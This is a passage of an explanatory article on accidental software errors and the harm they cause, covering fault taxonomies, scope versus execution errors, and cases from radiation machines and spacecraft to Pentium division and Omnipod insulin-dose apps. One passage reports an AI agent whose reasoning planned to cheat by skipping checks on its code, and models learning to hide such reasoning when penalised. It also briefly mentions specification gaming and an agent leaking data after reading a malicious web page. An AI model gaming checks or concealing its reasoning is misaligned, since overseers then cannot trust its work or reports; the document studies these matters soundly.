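# Accidental Software Errors in Robots, Cars, Calculators and AI Systems, and the Harm They Cause

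## How a programming mistake becomes an injury

An accidental software error is a mistake that somebody makes while writing, configuring or specifying a program, without meaning to hurt anyone. Such errors have injured and killed people. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, a review article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, attributes fatal radiation overdoses in Panama in 2001 to poorly engineered software, and likens them to the overdoses that another radiation machine, the Therac-25, had given some 15 years earlier. It is harder to establish how programming mistakes hurt people, how often they do so, and what prevents it, because most mistakes in most programs never hurt anybody.

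### From fault to harm

A fault is a mistake in a program, its data or its specification (the description of what the program should do), whether or not it has had any effect. A failure occurs when a system does not do what people require of it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes the steps between the two. A fault lies dormant until some input or condition activates it, which puts a wrong value somewhere inside the machine. The paper uses the word "error" only for this wrong internal state. Often an error has no further effect, because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it or never uses it. But the error may also spread from one calculation to the next. The system fails only when the error reaches the machine's output, such as a motor's movement, a beam or a number on a screen.

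According to the same account, most faults that remain in large programs are elusive, meaning that they become active only under complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests. These combinations are rare and hard to reproduce. This partly explains why a machine can work for years before it hurts someone.

A failure can lead to an injury by creating a hazard, a state of the system that can injure someone if the surroundings allow it. Thomas (2013), in teaching slides on hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state that, together with worst-case conditions outside the system, will lead to a loss. For example, a lift door open on an empty shaft is a hazard even before anyone steps through it. Guidance from the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, treats only states of the system as hazards, excluding states of the environment and breakdowns of single parts.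 This restriction is practical because engineers can design the states of a machine but have little control over who walks past it.

Accidental harm is harm that no developer, user or attacker intended. Ladkin quotes the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who defines an accident as undesired and unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected".

A programming mistake can lead to an injury even when no part breaks. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor when the warming liquid, ethylbenzene, reacted with the catalyst pellets and produced gas, a reaction everyone had believed impossible. An automatic protection system then closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release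 it, and the reactor burst. The blast and burning pellets hit two people. Until the reactor burst, every physical protection had worked as designed. The process-control software suited normal operation but gave the operators little or no help during a restart, and it did not stop the process as temperature and pressure climbed.

Leveson concludes that software "fails" only when the hardware under it does. Software leads to losses when it does what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. Avižienis and colleagues define failure more broadly, judging it against what the system is for rather than its written specification. By their definition, a program that faithfully follows a bad specification has failed, and the fault is in the specification. The two accounts describe the same events and differ only in how they use the word. The broader definition is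 more useful for tracing injuries because it can count a program as having failed even when it followed its instructions.

### Accident, misuse, attack and misalignment

The same injury can result from misuse, an attack or an accident. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, and the system may be working perfectly. In an attack, somebody interferes with someone else's system. In an accident, nobody intends harm, although the cause may well be a deliberate choice. Avižienis and colleagues count among nonmalicious faults the trade-offs that developers make to save money or preserve speed without realising that they are creating a fault. They also distinguish incompetence from honest accident, though the harm is unintended in both, and leave it to boards of inquiry and courts to decide which occurred.

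An attack usually needs an existing weakness, which is typically an innocent programming mistake. The same mistake can therefore injure someone by accident and also be exploited by an intruder.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) define misalignment risks as those that arise when AI systems pursue goals different from what humans intended, even though the humans meant well. They list accidents separately, as something that makes every other risk more likely and more severe, but acknowledge that their categories overlap. Their misalignment category includes "specification gaming", in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. A developer who writes down the wrong goal has made a specification mistake much like any other, so misalignment can also be the result of an accidental software error.

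Damage done by an AI system can reasonably be called an accident if its instructions were wrong or it misread them, but not if it had registered that the developer did not want the action and took it anyway. Outsiders seldom have the evidence to tell which happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a test in which the written reasoning of an OpenAI agent (an AI model that takes actions through tools) contained a strategy for cheating by skipping the checks on its code. Without that record, the missing checks might have looked like an ordinary bug. The paper also cites a finding that penalising such reasoning can lead models to hide the behaviour, so the record is not always reliable.

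As quoted by Ezell and colleagues, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, officially defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. Any count based on this definition mixes accidents with misuse. The OECD defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is broader than the dangerous state that safety engineers call a hazard.

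Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to AI developers who equate a safe system with one that meets its makers' intent. Her example is an automated car whose makers want it to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car could get into the correct lane before every turn and still cause a crash by violating the safety requirement.

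### The program and its surroundings

Every program has a task scope, meaning the inputs, conditions, duration, objects, priorities and permissions its developers intend it to work with. For automated vehicles, part of this scope is formally called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. Khlaaf wants to extend the idea to AI systems in general, arguing that nobody can assess a model's risks unless someone has set limits on its uses.

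Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two researchers then working with AT&T Bell Laboratories, gave the relation between a program and its surroundings an exact form. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, distinguish three descriptions. The requirement, R, is what the customer wants to be true in the world. The specification, S, is how the machine should behave at the points where it touches the world. The environment properties, E, are facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The developer's job is to find an S such that

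S, E ⊢ R

which reads: from the specification and the environment properties together, the requirement follows. In plain words, a program that meets its specification gives people what they need only if the assumptions about the world are true.

Jackson and Zave use the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that nobody enters without paying, so entries must never exceed coins. The computer can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect entries or make anyone insert a coin. The program therefore has to rely on facts about the turnstile. Each entry follows exactly one push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping ensures that at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. From these facts, they derive that the program can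 meet the requirement by locking the barrier less than 760 milliseconds after the number of pushes reaches the number of coins.

Now suppose the damper wears out and a second visitor can push after 400 milliseconds. A program that locks at 700 milliseconds still satisfies its specification, but people can get in without paying, and the zoo loses the price of a ticket each time. The code hasn't changed, but E is now false, so R no longer holds.

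In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw airport because of the same gap between what was required and what the software tested. The aircraft had an interlock, a device that prevents a dangerous action unless conditions are safe. Interlocks are usually separate from the software, but in the Airbus, software carried out the check. The interlock was meant to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, while the aircraft was still in the air. The requirement was that the aircraft be on the ground, but the software tested for pulses from turning wheels. The aircraft aquaplaned on the wet runway, so the wheels did not turn and the software kept reverse thrust off. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, which gives this account in simplified form, suggests that engineers might have examined the assumption more carefully if they had stated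 the rule in terms of being on the ground.

The formula also helps investigators decide where to look after an accident. The code may not do what S describes, or E may never have been true or may have stopped being true. This distinction separates the main types of fault. R may also have left out something people needed.

### An invented example: the gate

How a rare fault turns into a steady number of injuries is easiest to see with figures. These are invented. A motorised gate closes 1,000 times a day, and each closing involves one input to its program. One input in 100,000 triggers a fault that makes the gate close when it should stay open. A safety sensor should then stop it, but misses 1 time in 50. A person is in the way 1 time in 20. For one gate, the expected number of injuries a day is

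1,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.00001

| Event | One gate | 10,000 gates |
|---|---|---|
| The fault becomes active | once in 100 days | 100 times a day |
| The sensor misses as well | once in 5,000 days (about 14 years) | twice a day |
| A person is also in the way | once in 100,000 days (about 274 years) | once in 10 days, or about 36 times a year |

The owner of a single gate will probably never see an injury and could honestly call the gate safe, but the manufacturer of 10,000 gates should expect someone to be injured about every ten days. The owner's first warning is that the gate closes oddly three or four times a year without touching anyone.

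Multiplying the figures in this way assumes they are independent. The 1 in 50 has to be the rate at which the sensor misses *when the fault is active*, which may be very different from the average over all closings. Suppose low sunlight both produces the odd input and dazzles the sensor, which then misses every second time. The yearly toll across 10,000 gates rises from about 36 to about 900. If the same program reads the sensor, and the fault freezes that part too, the sensor misses every time and the toll is about 1,800. The last factor can also be wrong. If the odd input arises only when somebody stands in the gateway, a person is in the way every time, which multiplies the original figure by 20. Dependence can also lower the toll. If a fault becomes active only at three in the morning, there may never be anyone in the gateway when it does.

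Adding a second sensor cuts the rate of misses from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2,500 only if the two sensors fail independently. If the same sunlight dazzles both, the rate stays close to 1 in 50. Avižienis and colleagues use "related faults" for faults with a shared cause and "common-mode failures" for failures that come from similar errors. Identical copies are a reasonable defence against random hardware wear, but they do much less against a design mistake, because every copy contains it. For faults that the same input reliably activates, Avižienis and colleagues call for channels with separate designs.

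The first figure in the calculation, 1 in 100,000, is also harder to apply to software. Khlaaf stresses that software failures are systematic, not random, so the same conditions produce the same fault until somebody changes the design. The figure therefore depends on the traffic at the gate as much as on the code. At another site the triggering input might never occur, or might occur every morning. And since all 10,000 gates run the same program, the 36 injuries may not be spread over the year, and could all happen on one day if a particular date triggers the fault.

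### What it means for software to cause an accident

In the simplest sense, a software fault caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the fault, with everything else unchanged. By this counterfactual test, the fault in the gate's program was a cause, and so were the sensor's missed detection and the decision to buy a gate with only one sensor. All three were necessary, but none was enough alone. The test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the injury. Removing just one would not have prevented it, so the test wrongly finds that neither was a cause, and investigators have to consider the faults together.

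Avižienis and colleagues observe that later examination often traces system failures to several coexisting faults. They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which makes the investigator's judgement part of the definition. Leveson sorts causes into three levels: the events themselves, the conditions that led directly to them, and the systemic reasons those conditions existed. At Moerdijk, the events were the gas, the closed line and the explosion. The conditions included too few temperature sensors in the reactors and control software that did not help with restarts. At the systemic level, the composition of the catalyst had changed since the tests that showed it did not react with ethylbenzene, and nobody had tested it again.

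People choose which of these to call "the cause" based on what they want to do about it. A court wants to know who is responsible for the injury, while an engineer wants to know what to change. Ezell and colleagues give a practical reason to consider several causes, using the example of an AI agent that leaks private data after reading a malicious web page. The developer can filter the agent's inputs better, and access to the page can be blocked. Each fix is still useful when the other has been made.

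The operator is usually the easiest cause to name. The Moerdijk operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, and they did not respond to the alarms. They had no training in starting up the plant, had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and expected alarms during a restart. Leveson complains that most accident reports would stop after recording the software and human "failures".

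## Types of programming error, and those that mistake the scope of the task

A program can hurt someone through an execution error or a scope error. In an execution error, the program does not do what its designer meant, even within its task scope. In a scope error, the program carries out its instructions, but the designer misjudged the scope of the task.

The motorised gate from the invented example could have either kind of error. Suppose the designer wants it to stay open whenever something blocks a light beam across the gateway. If the programmer makes an execution error by writing the condition backwards, the gate closes on anyone standing in the beam. Suppose instead that the code is right, but the beam crosses the gateway a metre above the ground. A crawling toddler passes under it, and the gate closes as designed. This is a scope error, because the designer wrongly assumed that an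 unbroken beam means an empty gateway.

To tell an execution error from a scope error, an investigator can ask what the designer meant the program to do with the input that led to the harm. It is an execution error if the designer meant the program to do something else, and a scope error if the designer meant it to do exactly what it did or never considered such an input. In Jackson and Zave's terms, an execution error breaks the specification S, while a scope error usually comes from a mistake in E or R.

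Race conditions, whose effect depends on the order in which two processes happen to run, are execution errors. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* links the lethal doses from the Therac-25 radiation machine to how fast operators entered data, which nobody meant to affect the dose. Testers who compare a program with its specification have a fair chance of finding execution errors, but they will usually miss a scope error because the specification contains the same mistake.

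### Seven kinds of scope error

The seven kinds follow the parts of the task scope and are this reference's own division, not an established standard. They overlap, and when a fault fits two, the better label is the one that names the assumption an engineer would have to correct.

**The range of values.** The designer assumes that a number will stay within certain limits, but the program receives one outside them. An engineer can recognise this fault by looking up what the program should do with a value beyond each limit. If nobody has decided, the fault may already be there. *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, lists this question first, followed by what the software should do if an expected input never arrives. The rocket Ariane 501 was lost in 1996 to a numerical overflow. Engineers had judged this overflow physically impossible on the earlier Ariane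 4, according to lecture slides by Easterbrook (2005).

Some errors come from mistaking the meaning or unit of a value. The number looks ordinary but stands for something other than what the designer assumed, such as feet instead of metres. Checking that the number is within its limits often doesn't reveal the fault. A better test is to have the people responsible for sending and receiving the value write down separately what it measures, in which unit and from which starting point, and then compare their answers. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of an error of this kind.

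A designer may underestimate a program's running time, so that it works for the expected period but goes wrong if people leave it on for longer. To test for this, an engineer can run the program well past that period and then restart it. If the trouble goes away and slowly comes back, running time is the likely cause. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an incoming Scud missile because a rounding error had grown over time.

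**Errors about the surroundings** occur when the designer assumes something about the place, the weather or the neighbouring equipment that does not hold everywhere. To test for this kind of error, an engineer can move the unchanged program to a different setting, or simulate the move, and see whether it still works. On their first overseas deployment in 2007, F-22 fighter aircraft lost navigation and communication when they crossed the International Date Line. Longitude changes sign near that line, so an engineer could also describe this as a range error.

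Some errors occur when a program encounters a kind of object or person it was not designed to recognise. To look for them, an engineer can list everything the program can tell apart, then everyone and everything likely to be at the site, and check how the program treats whatever appears only on the second list. Waymo recalled the software in its driverless taxis after some of them ran into gates and chains.

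A program often serves several aims, and the designer may put the wrong one first. This error shows only when the aims conflict, so a tester has to create a conflict and check which one the program puts first. At the Moerdijk chemical plant, the protection system kept liquid out of the flare but in doing so trapped gas in the reactor.

**What the program may act on.** The designer gives the program access to files, memory or machinery that the task does not require, or lets it act on them at the wrong moment. To find this fault, an engineer can list everything the program can alter, cross out what the task needs, and consider what damage the program could do with the rest. During the Apollo 8 flight of 1968, a mistaken command erased computer memory, and the crew or controllers had to repair the damage by hand. The same fault matters for AI agents because people use them to run commands and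 change files.

### How the division fits established terms

A requirements error is a mistake in the statement of what a system should do. Most scope errors are also requirements errors, but the one behind the Warsaw runway accident was not. The requirement was sound, and the engineers made their mistake afterwards, when they chose turning wheels as the sign that the plane was on the ground.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the term "functional insufficiency" for an incomplete specification or inadequate technical performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing in the car has broken. An incomplete specification corresponds closely to a scope error, inadequate performance less so. For example, a camera's inability to see through fog is a technical limit, and the designers make a scope error only if they let the car drive in fog as though the camera could see.

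The taxonomy of Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr classifies faults by several criteria, including when a fault arose, whether a person or a natural process caused it, and whether anyone meant harm. Execution errors and scope errors both usually count as human-made, nonmalicious development faults. The taxonomy therefore works well for separating programming mistakes from worn-out parts and sabotage, but it does not by itself separate a slip in the code from a wrong assumption about the world.

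Standards also differ over the word "error". Khlaaf follows an international vocabulary in which it covers both a wrong internal state and a human action that produces a wrong result. "Programming error" uses the second meaning. She also quotes the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, under which removing the cause of a systematic failure may mean changing the documentation as well as the design. Mistakes in documentation can therefore cause software failures, just as mistakes in code can.

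### What researchers found when they counted causes

Several researchers have counted the causes of software faults, though none used this division. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, studied faults with potentially significant or catastrophic effects that engineers found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each fault, she asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake led to it, and what weakness in the development process made the mistake likely.

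The largest group in her study was behavioural faults, in which the software performed a required function incorrectly. These made up 52 per cent of the safety-related faults on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo. The other groups were missing operations, wrong values in conditions or limits, and faulty interaction with other parts of the system. Wrong conditions or limits were especially dangerous, since 73 per cent of them were safety-related.

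The same fault can count as a program that breaks its specification or as a programmer's misunderstanding of the task, depending on how far back the investigator traces its cause. On the figures above alone, about half the faults look like execution errors. But according to a 2017 summary of Lutz's paper, the main human cause of the behavioural faults, the missing operations and the wrong conditions was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors of that sort. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other groups, often the systems engineers, and seldom from misunderstandings within a team. Errors that did not affect safety more often came from the design phase.

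The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorted incidents by the stage of a project at which their main cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a notice for building managers, gives the results for 34 incidents involving control systems:

| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
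| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The 44 per cent amounts to only 15 incidents. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) uses an analysis unchanged since the 1995 edition, and its purpose was to show from actual cases that people could have prevented obvious defects. Cases chosen for that purpose are a poor basis for estimating how common each cause is. The percentages also cover whole control systems, including sensors, wiring and valves, rather than programming errors alone. The figure for changes after commissioning is still useful because it shows that a specification that was right at first can become wrong later.

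Prokop's study is larger and more recent. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting every incident they could document in which software behaved unexpectedly and might, in hindsight, have been written differently. They found 55, dating from 1962 to 2023, of which 31 involved spacecraft. Seven incidents caused deaths. The software produced wrong output in 85 per cent of the incidents and stopped in the other 15 per cent. The error originated in the code or logic in 58 per cent of cases, in stored or configurable data in 16 per cent, in unexpected sensor input in 15 per cent, and in commands from operators in 11 per cent.

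Prokop also judged that 40 per cent of the incidents happened because code was missing, meaning that extra code could have prevented them. Only 10 of the 55 incidents (18 per cent) came from what she calls traditional computer science or poor programming, a category that includes race conditions and typing mistakes. NASA (2023) also gives 18 per cent in a bulletin on the data, although the paper's abstract gives 16 per cent.

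Prokop's categories do not match the ones used here, so the 18 per cent cannot be read as the share of execution errors. Her ten programming cases include Ariane 501 and the Patriot, which this report counts as scope errors. They leave out a coefficient with the wrong sign in the space shuttle's engine controller, which she classes as a data error but which looks much more like an execution error.

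Apollo and Autoware are open-source automated driving systems whose developers publish their code changes. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes how Garcia and colleagues examined such changes by hand and identified 499 bugs. They sorted the bugs into 13 root causes, such as algorithm, data and memory, and recorded 20 symptoms, such as wrong speed or trajectory, across 18 components. These causes mostly describe what was wrong inside the program. The label "algorithm", for example, does not distinguish between the right method implemented badly and a method that could not handle road conditions.

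A later study of the same two systems, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), matched 2,473 instances of symptoms with types of repair. Corrections to the flow of data through the program appeared 364 times, across many different symptoms. This helps developers decide what to test. But the type of repair alone doesn't identify the cause of the error, because developers can make the same change to fix a typing slip or to account for a new discovery about traffic.

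The survey also reports a study by Tang and colleagues of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They collected 235 bugs from 1,293 proposed code changes and 694 reported issues. The largest group, at 31.48 per cent, concerned the connection between the software and different models of car, followed by bugs in planning and control at 25.95 per cent. The large share of connection bugs fits Lutz's finding that problems concentrate where software meets the rest of the system. Some of these connection bugs may be scope errors, in which programmers misjudged the kinds of car the software would have to work with, though others may be simple mistakes in the code for one model.

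These counts give good reason to believe that misunderstood or missing requirements are a major source of dangerous software faults, at least in spacecraft and industrial control. They do not show that programmers make more scope errors than execution errors, because Lutz counted faults that had survived until late testing, and Prokop counted incidents that mostly happened after all testing was over. Earlier tests would have removed many slips in the code but left wrong assumptions in place. The driving studies cover bugs that developers caught and fixed, many of which could never have hurt anybody, so the share of each error type in those studies is not comparable with its share in accidents.

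### The Mars Climate Orbiter under different schemes

Prokop's table attributes the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter to a confusion of metric and imperial units. Accounts of the loss usually name the units as the pound-force second and the newton second. Both measure impulse, which here is the force of a thruster's push on the spacecraft multiplied by how long the push lasts. One program supplied the figures in pound-force seconds, and another read them as newton seconds.

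One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton seconds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thruster delivers 10 pound-force seconds, or about 44.5 newton seconds. The first program sends the number 10, and the second treats it as 10 newton seconds, underestimating the push by a factor of about 4.45. After 100 such firings, the calculated total is 1,000 newton seconds and the true total is about 4,450. Each number looks reasonable, and both programs do their arithmetic correctly.

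Under the sevenfold division, this is a scope error about the unit of a value. Of the other schemes in the table below, only Prokop's has a published classification of this case. The other entries come from applying each scheme's definitions to the same facts.

| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Mars Climate Orbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Prokop | Where in the software the error arose | Data error; not missing code, not poor programming |
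| Lutz | Type of program fault, then its human and process causes | Interface fault, probably with poor communication behind it |
| HSE | Stage of the project | Specification, or design and implementation |
| Avižienis and colleagues | Origin, intent and other viewpoints | Human-made, nonmalicious development fault |
| ISO 21448, by analogy | Malfunction or insufficiency | Insufficient specification, if nobody had fixed the unit |

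These labels are compatible, but each suggests a different remedy. Prokop recommends that experts on the entire system validate configurable data before a flight, even when the code has not changed. Lutz recommends closer attention to interfaces and more informal talk between teams. To choose between the two HSE stages, an investigator would need the document that defined the data. If that document did not state the unit, the specification was at fault, but if it required newton seconds, somebody implemented it wrongly.

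The case also shows a weakness in the test based on what the designer meant, because a large system has many designers. If the people who wrote the first program meant it to produce pound-force seconds, it did what they intended. An engineer responsible for the whole system, who wanted newton seconds throughout, would say the same program had an execution error. Calling it a scope error is still more informative, because that identifies the assumption that needed checking.

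Even a single scheme can be hard to apply consistently. In 1999, a missing decimal in a data file sent a Titan rocket's upper stage out of control and left a military satellite in the wrong orbit. Prokop classes both this loss and the one caused by a choice of unit that same year as data errors, but counts only the missing decimal as poor programming. The distinction is defensible, because choosing a unit is a decision rather than a slip, but another analyst could easily have grouped the two together.

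### Whether a wrong specification is a programming error

Many engineers would object that a wrong specification is not a programming error, because a programmer who faithfully codes it has done the job and the mistake belongs to whoever wrote it. Good evidence supports them. In an article published by NASA (2013), spacecraft engineers reported that they had traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not to coding errors. *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2017), a summary of work by Leveson, reports that the software behaved as designed in almost all software-related aerospace accidents, the same pattern she describes at Moerdijk.

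The objection also matters in practice. Among her 55 incidents, Prokop found none that came from the choice of programming language, the compiler (which translates code into machine instructions), the development tools or the operating system. A manager who responded to a "programming error" by buying better tools or hiring more careful programmers would probably have prevented few of those losses.

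Programmers seldom receive the complete specification that the objection assumes. Prokop thinks that requirements in practice contain far too little detail to prevent many of these errors. She doubts that anyone should have been expected to write a requirement about crossing the International Date Line, and suggests that a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the fault. When the specification doesn't cover a case, whoever writes the code decides what happens, often without noticing the decision. Programmers can also protect people against some mistakes in the specification. Lutz recommends requirements for "defensive design", which includes checking that inputs are valid and guarding against overflow.

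Those who object to calling a mistake about the scope of the task a programming error are right that the term should not imply the programmer was careless. Their argument about causes is less convincing, because the wrong assumption still reaches the injured person through the program, and an investigator who looked only for departures from the specification would miss it.

### Whether any failure can be called a scope error afterwards

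A more serious difficulty is hindsight. After an accident, someone can always describe the circumstances as ones the designer failed to foresee. By this reasoning, the Therac-25's programmers made a scope error because they did not foresee operators who typed quickly. Prokop notes that one could argue the software performed exactly as programmed in all 55 of her incidents. Her figure of 40 per cent for absent code comes from asking whether extra code could have averted the problem, and she acknowledges that it is much easier to know what to add once the accident has happened.

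Saying that an error mistook the scope of the task explains little if every failure qualifies, so the label needs two conditions that some failures do not meet. First, the program must have handled the input as its designer intended, or the designer must have had no intention for such an input. This excludes the Therac-25. Second, the investigator must be able to name the false assumption and show, from a document, an analysis or a test plan written before the accident, that the designers relied on it. Ariane 501 easily meets this second condition, because the analysis for Ariane 4 had ruled out the overflow. The F-22 case is weaker. If the only evidence is that no document mentioned the date line, an investigator can conclude that a case was missing but not what anybody believed about it.

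Designers can hold a false assumption without having had reason to know better. Prokop tried to identify such cases by counting "unknown-unknowns", which nobody could have discovered with reasonable effort. She found nine, or 16 per cent of the total, and calls the category highly subjective. One of the nine is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software responded to faulty sensor input in two crashes that killed 346 people. That classification is hard to accept, since engineers know that sensors fail and routinely plan for it.

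Hindsight is much less of a problem if engineers use the categories before an accident. They can check for problems with out-of-range values, units or permissions before a system is built, and Jaffe and colleagues' checklist already covers missing and out-of-range inputs. This works best if the same mistakes recur, and some evidence suggests they do. NASA (2026) describes an assessment that used generative AI to extract every hazard with a software element from a database shared by several programmes. The same types of software hazard occurred repeatedly across the Orion spacecraft, the SLS and Ares I rockets, the planned Gateway station and related systems. Engineers had recorded these hazards in advance, so the finding does not depend on hindsight.

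## Calculators that give a wrong dose or a wrong risk

A calculator only outputs a number, so it can hurt someone only if a person or another machine acts on that number. The number may be an insulin dose, a radiation treatment time or a patient's chance of a heart attack. The harm depends on how wrong the number is and whether anyone checks it against something else before using it.

### Faults in the arithmetic itself

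Hewlett-Packard introduced the HP-35 in 1972 at $395. In *The HP-35 Design* (2011), Cochran, who developed the calculator's algorithms, describes it as the first pocket calculator with a full set of scientific functions. Its best-known fault was in the exponential function, though it is easy to mistake for a wrong logarithm. Early machines calculated the natural logarithm of 2.02 correctly, but if the owner then pressed the exponential key, which undoes a logarithm, the display showed 2 instead of 2.02.

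Laporte (2006), in *The Bugs in HP 35 early ROM*, found the cause by reasoning through the calculator's method, then confirmed it in a simulator. The calculator computes an exponential using a short list of logarithms in its memory: ln 2, ln 1.1, ln 1.01, ln 1.001 and so on. It subtracts each one as many times as it will fit, then multiplies the matching factors together. Since 2.02 is 2 × 1.01, ln 2 and ln 1.01 should each fit exactly once. But the calculator had rounded the logarithm of 2.02 to ten digits, 0.7030975114. Subtracting ln 2 left 0.009950330847, about four trillionths less than the stored value of ln 1.01, 0.00995033085093, so ln 1.01 did not fit. The calculator instead subtracted ln 1.001 nine times, ln 1.0001 nine times and ln 1.00001 five times.

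This longer route failed because the machine had no room for the result. When it multiplied the factors back together, one digit had to go above 9, the machine had nowhere to store the carry, and the answer lost the extra 1 per cent. Hewlett-Packard fixed this with two instructions that cleared seven meaningless digits from the remainder and kept the total just below the limit.

In a later article, *The "eln(2.02) = 2" bug fully elucidated* (2006), Laporte estimates that Hewlett-Packard had sold about 25,000 machines when the problem became known, and that owners returned about 5,000 for new memory chips. An answer 1 per cent too low could cause errors in engineering work, but neither Laporte nor Cochran reports that the bug hurt anyone.

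A division fault in Intel's Pentium processor became public in 1994. The chip divides using a table of values, and some entries were missing. Intel blamed a faulty script for leaving out five. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip's circuitry, counts 16 missing entries and traces them to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. Only five of the 16 cause wrong answers, and the wrong digits appear no earlier than the fifth significant figure.

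Intel estimated that the average Pentium user would encounter a division error once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated that errors could occur as often as once every 24 days, and it stopped selling Pentium computers. The estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000, mainly because the companies assumed different numbers of divisions per day. With random numbers, about one division in nine billion gives an error beyond ordinary rounding. At that rate, Intel's estimate implies roughly 900 divisions a day. IBM assumed 4.2 million a day, and its estimate implies an error in about one of every 100 million divisions.

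The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt studied the fault independently. Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports that he found error rates from one in 40 billion operations on random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications. Gwennap noted in the trade journal *Microprocessor Report* that simple arithmetic in a common spreadsheet program could reproduce the error. Both companies' figures therefore depended on the inputs as well as the chip, as with the invented gate. The documented harm was to Intel, which spent $475 million replacing chips.

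### Insulin doses with the wrong digits

Omnipod 5, made by the US company Insulet, delivers insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. A phone app controls a small pump worn on the body. The user can also request a single extra dose, called a bolus, for example to cover a meal. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, a fall in blood sugar that can kill.

In 2023 the Android app had a fault in the box where users could change the suggested bolus. The app ignored a decimal point if it was typed first, although it read 0.2 correctly. Someone who typed .2 requested 2 units instead of 0.2, and someone who typed .20 could request 20 units, a hundred times the intended dose.

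Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023) advised customers that they could safely keep using the app because it always delivered the amount shown on the screen. Users could check that amount in the dose box, on a confirmation screen, and during delivery. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), placed the recall in its most serious class. The FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* warned of severe hypoglycaemia and death.

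The FDA's view is easier to defend, because Insulet had received two reports of injury even though the screens showed the dose. Some users evidently did not notice the mistake in time, and people who have just typed a dose have little reason to expect a different one on the next screen.

The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) describes a fault in Insulet's iPhone app that could turn an insulin dose of 0,1 units into 1 unit. The app did not recognise the comma as a decimal mark. Insulet distributed the app only in the United States, where people write decimals with a point, and the designers had assumed that every user there would do so. But owners can set their phones to the number format of another country, and many countries use a comma.

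The September fault involved the iPhone's magnifying feature. If a user held a finger on an entry field to enlarge it and tapped a number at the same time, the app entered the digit twice, so 3 could become 33. The fault has its own FDA recall record, *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System. Omnipod 5 iOS application* (2025). The May recall covered all version 1 releases of the app, and the September recall covered all version 2 releases. The later fault may therefore have been a regression, meaning that an update broke something that had worked before, but the version numbers alone are not proof.

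| Notice | Fault | Extent | Reported injuries | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Android | Decimal point lost if typed first | 28,919 devices in the US | 2, no deaths | Version 1.2.4, released 7 December 2023 |
| May 2025, iPhone | Comma not recognised as a decimal separator | 122,823 downloads, about 80,000 active users | No figure published | Update to all phones, promised within weeks |
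| September 2025, iPhone | Digit entered twice | 174,013 units | No figure published | Update to all phones |

The extent of the 2023 fault is less certain than the table suggests, because the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 App* (2024) lists 27,000 users across the United States, Germany and Britain. There is no injury figure for 2025, but people may still have been hurt. The FDA put both 2025 faults in a less serious class than the 2023 one.

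### A heart-risk score built on the wrong facts

QRISK2 is a formula that British doctors have used to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. TPP's patient record system, SystmOne, had a built-in version that could take the patient's details from the record. Records store diagnoses and other facts as codes, so someone has to list which codes count as a "yes" to each question in the formula. TPP's lists contained mistakes. As a hypothetical example, if the list for smokers left out one of the codes for heavy smoking, the calculator would score some heavy smokers as non-smokers.

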